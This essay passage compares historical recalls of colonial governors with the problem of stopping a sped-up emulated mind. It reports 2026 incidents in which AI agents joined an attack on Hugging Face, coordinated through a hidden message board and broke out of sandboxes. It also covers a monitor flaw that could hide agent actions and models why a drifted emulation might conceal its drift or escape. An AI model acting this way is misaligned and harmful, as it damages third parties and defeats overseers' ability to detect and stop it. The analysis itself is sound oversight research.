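His successor, Godeheu, brought 2,000 soldiers. He also had orders to arrest Dupleix if necessary, according to another encyclopedia entry, *Joseph Francois Dupleix*. Dupleix sailed for France on 12 October. He had spent his own fortune on his policy, and the company refused to repay it. There was no trial, but the dispute continued in print. Dupleix published his case against the company in 1759, Godeheu answered in 1760, and pamphlets kept appearing until 1764, the year after Dupleix died.

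The same entry says that the recall immediately ruined what was left of his work. Dodwell disagrees, and gives better evidence. Godeheu removed the agent, but his treaty with the English was provisional, no French garrison withdrew under it, and the French still held the same conquered territory when war broke out in 1756.

Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the English company from 1772 to 1785, survived two attempts to remove him. In 1775, when his opponents controlled his council, he authorised his representative in London to offer his resignation, then changed his mind. The representative offered it anyway in 1776, and the directors accepted. When the news reached Calcutta in June 1777, the senior councillor, General John Clavering, demanded the keys of the fort and the treasury. Hastings refused, and the Supreme Court in Calcutta sided with him. In 1782 the House of Commons resolved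 that the directors should recall him, and the directors agreed, but the company's shareholders overruled them.

Hastings finally resigned and sailed for England in February 1785. Edmund Burke brought charges against him the next year, including extortion from the ruler of Benares in 1781. His trial before the House of Lords opened in February 1788 and ended in April 1795, when the Lords acquitted him on every charge. By then he had been home for nearly ten years and had spent about £70,000 on his defence.

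Distance slowed both recalls, but it doesn't explain why only one worked. Godeheu succeeded because he had an army and a clear order, while Clavering failed because he had only a disputed letter that nobody in Calcutta was willing to enforce.

### The prospect of going home

Most agents never faced recall, but many hoped to go home, and this gave their superiors some power over them. A clerk in Calcutta might want an estate, good marriages for his children, or a seat in Parliament. Back home, he would have to live among the directors, the friends who had stood surety for him, and former colleagues who knew how he had made his money. An inquiry might be ten years away, but a man of thirty could expect to be alive for it and to care about the result.

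The same prospect also encouraged some misconduct, because living well at home was expensive. Dodwell reports that Robert Clive made £40,000 in about three years from managing supplies for the English company's troops. He went home in 1753 to enjoy it, spent too much, and was back in India in 1755. A man who wanted to retire rich and respected had good reason to avoid a scandal, but also to enrich himself discreetly.

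Agents had less to fear from an inquiry at home if they did not expect to return, for example because they were dying of fever or had settled abroad for good with a local family.

Hastings's long trial presumably frightened other governors, even though he was acquitted. But Parliament tightened its supervision of the Company in the same period, and the Company raised salaries in Bengal, so we cannot tell how much of any later improvement came from fear of a trial.

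### What "cannot be recalled" might mean

Someone who says a sped-up mind cannot be recalled may mean that no order would reach it in time, that nobody could stop it, or that it could never return to ordinary life.

Whether an order arrives in time depends on *k*. A delegate at *k* = 100 would live through Dupleix's 400 days in four days of clock time. The same 400 days would take less than ten hours at *k* = 1,000 and less than an hour at *k* = 10,000. Against a delegate at *k* = 1,000, a principal who can decide and act within a morning does better than the French government did against Dupleix, but she does much worse if her lawyers need a week.

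A principal who controls the hardware an emulation runs on can stop it without its cooperation, whereas Clavering needed Hastings to hand over the keys. The emulation experiences nothing while paused, so it can't destroy papers, appeal to a court or gather supporters. The principal can also act on weak evidence, because she can restart the emulation where it left off if it turns out to be innocent. A government that wrongly recalled a governor lost a year or more of his service and probably his goodwill.

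This assumes that she knows everywhere the delegate is running. A copy on somebody else's computer would keep running during the pause, and so might a forgotten copy on her own. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the family of experimental models mainly responsible. According to its technical report, staff had reported that all work involving those models was shut down by 23 July 2026. On 29 July they had to shut down one more version, which was little used.

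The claim about ordinary life may well be true after subjective centuries. A man returning from twenty years in India might find his parents dead and his friends middle-aged. An emulation that had worked for a subjective century at *k* = 1,000 would find its friends only five weeks older, but it might not remember their names. If the principal slowed it to ordinary speed, it could talk to them as easily as before, but it might have little reason to.

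Such a delegate is much like the agent who had settled abroad for good. The principal can still pause it, but she can't rely on it wanting a respected place among the people it once knew. That desire restrained agents when nobody was watching them, so without it she has to supervise the delegate more closely.

She might preserve some of that restraint by giving the delegate regular leave. Suppose it works for one clock day at *k* = 1,000, then spends a week at ordinary speed with people it knows. Each absence lasts about 2.7 subjective years, and its average speed is still about 126 times that of a human. Nobody knows whether a week's leave every few subjective years would keep an emulation attached to its old life.

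### Stopping depends on noticing

The power to stop a delegate is useless while the principal sees no reason to use it. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own AI agents were involved. The agents were not emulations, but the dates in OpenAI's report give an idea of how long a sped-up mind might have to act in similar circumstances before its principal noticed.

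| Interval | Clock time | Subjective time at *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From a team noticing messages between AI agents (about 26 May) to 20 July | 55 days | 151 years |
| From a security alert about their activity (27 June) to 20 July | 23 days | 63 years |
| From the end of the attack (13 July) to 20 July | 7 days | 19 years |
| From 20 July to the end of training on the main model involved (25 July) | 5 days | 14 years |

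The longest delays happened even though staff had evidence of the problem. After the alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which AI agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the service had failed, staff discovered that AI agents had taken it over. Staff took the service offline, but the leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

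Detection therefore requires someone to notice something odd, recognise that it matters and convince a person with the authority to stop the work. In this case the victim, Hugging Face, announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. The link became clear on 20 July, when the two companies found that they had been investigating the same stolen credentials.

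OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a faster system. Software continuously checks a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. For a delegate at *k* = 1,000, that hour would last 42 days.

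Fortune (2026) describes this as an automatic pause, but in OpenAI's own account its staff do the pausing. The difference would matter a great deal with a sped-up mind, because at *k* = 1,000 each minute of human hesitation gives it another 17 subjective hours. According to Fortune, Anthropic has built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. A system that acts before anyone deliberates suits a fast delegate better, but it will also interrupt honest work. If staff need an hour to clear each false alarm, the principal loses 42 subjective days of research each time.

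She could also set the run to stop every hour unless somebody renews it. The delegate could then stop without anyone detecting a problem. But a person who has renewed a run hundreds of times without incident will probably stop checking it closely.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give some evidence about whether developers will use the power to stop. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused all runs in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case when other work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

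Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no total. It estimates monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, a developer with a fixed amount of computing power would have to do about 17% less work. OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company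 had committed to delaying one of its own models for such a reason.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

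According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

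Anthropic's record is more mixed. It had committed to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but Axios reports that it rolled back this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026) that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

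Both companies stopped some work voluntarily and at some loss to themselves, which counts against the idea that developers will never use their power to stop. But they acted after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and they decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart. They also kept selling their existing products, and it would be harder to stop a system that provided most of a company's income.

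Pausing a faster delegate would also lose more work. At *k* = 1,000, a two-week pause would lose 38 years of an emulated researcher's work. The emulation would not notice the gap, so the whole loss would fall on the principal, who also decides whether to pause.

### Whether stopping an emulation is permissible

An emulation may have interests of its own, so actions that are routine with ordinary software might wrong it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her in simulated worlds, deceives her about where she is, erases her memories, and alters her values until it considers her safe to sell. Bradley and Saad describe ten ways this plausibly wrongs her, including destruction, deception, surveillance and confinement. They think there is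 a strong presumption against creating an emulation and trying to align it, though they don't claim that doing so ethically is impossible.

Bradley and Saad's most direct argument is about deletion. Deleting a copy that has become a distinct person destroys that person, which ordinary morality permits only in special circumstances such as unavoidable self-defence. The company can't easily claim self-defence, because most of the copies it deletes pose no immediate threat. Bradley and Saad compare deleting them to assassinating innocent scientists because they could misuse their abilities. If Emma is more dangerous than any scientist, that is because the company chose to create her knowing the danger.

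A principal whose delegate has already attacked someone has a stronger claim to self-defence. But if she can pause the delegate and store it safely, she can protect people without deleting it. She would need another reason to justify deletion, such as a serious risk that somebody will steal the stored copy and run it.

Pausing looks much easier to justify. A paused emulation feels no pain or boredom and loses none of its subjective life if the principal restarts it. The length of the pause still matters, because the emulation's friends and family go on aging during a pause of ten years. If the principal never restarts it, the result for the emulation is the same as deletion. When she pauses it, she should therefore name who will review the case and set a deadline for the review.

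Resetting an emulation to a checkpoint falls between the two. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive some loss of memory, and losing an hour is probably no worse than forgetting an evening. A reset that removes forty subjective years also removes friendships, convictions and most of what the emulation had become. The older person has arguably died, even if the mind that wakes afterwards is the person who volunteered.

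Consent might make some of this permissible. Emma never volunteered for anything, and Bradley and Saad object to relying on consent that the company produced by deceiving and altering her. A researcher who agrees to pauses and resets before her brain is scanned gives better consent, since nobody has altered her values. But it is doubtful that she can also consent to deletion on behalf of someone forty years older who no longer wants it.

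The principal might reply that the emulation has a good life on balance and would not exist without these conditions. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who notes that he can't justify punching a colleague by saying he once helped her get a large pay rise. They add that a pleasant life for one copy does nothing for one that the company has already deleted.

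### Disgrace and deletion

Deletion is a much harsher penalty than disgrace, but it isn't always a better deterrent. An emulation that expects to be deleted if its principal discovers drift has a reason to hide the drift, and perhaps to escape. Bradley and Saad note that a prisoner may behave well without sharing the prison's aims, and that an emulation could similarly act as its testers want so that they release it.

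Suppose an emulation realises that its aims have drifted. Let continued running be worth 1 to it and deletion 0, and let *d* be the chance that the principal discovers the drift if it says nothing. If she deletes every drifted emulation she discovers, silence is worth 1 − *d*. If she offers an emulation that confesses some form of retirement worth *r*, then it does better to confess when:

*r* > 1 − *d*

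If *d* is 0.3, the emulation gains by confessing only if retirement is worth more than 70% of continued running. If she also deletes emulations that confess, *r* is zero, and confessing never leaves the emulation better off, even if discovery is certain. An emulation that still cares about her aims might confess anyway, but the one she most needs to hear from may care about them least. Promising retirement at ordinary speed could therefore make her safer and be better for the emulation, if it believes her.

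Disgrace came in degrees, and a governor might lose a promotion, his friends' respect or most of his fortune, so he usually still had something to lose by behaving worse. An emulation that has already done enough to earn deletion has no further penalty to fear. The threat of deletion also fails to deter an emulation that regards the survival of its other copies as its own.

Deletion does have the advantage that a principal can make it immediate. Hastings waited nearly ten years after his return for a verdict, which would be nearly ten thousand subjective years at *k* = 1,000. A principal could pause the delegate during her inquiry so that it experienced no delay, but disgrace would still work only if the delegate still wanted the good opinion of the people judging it.
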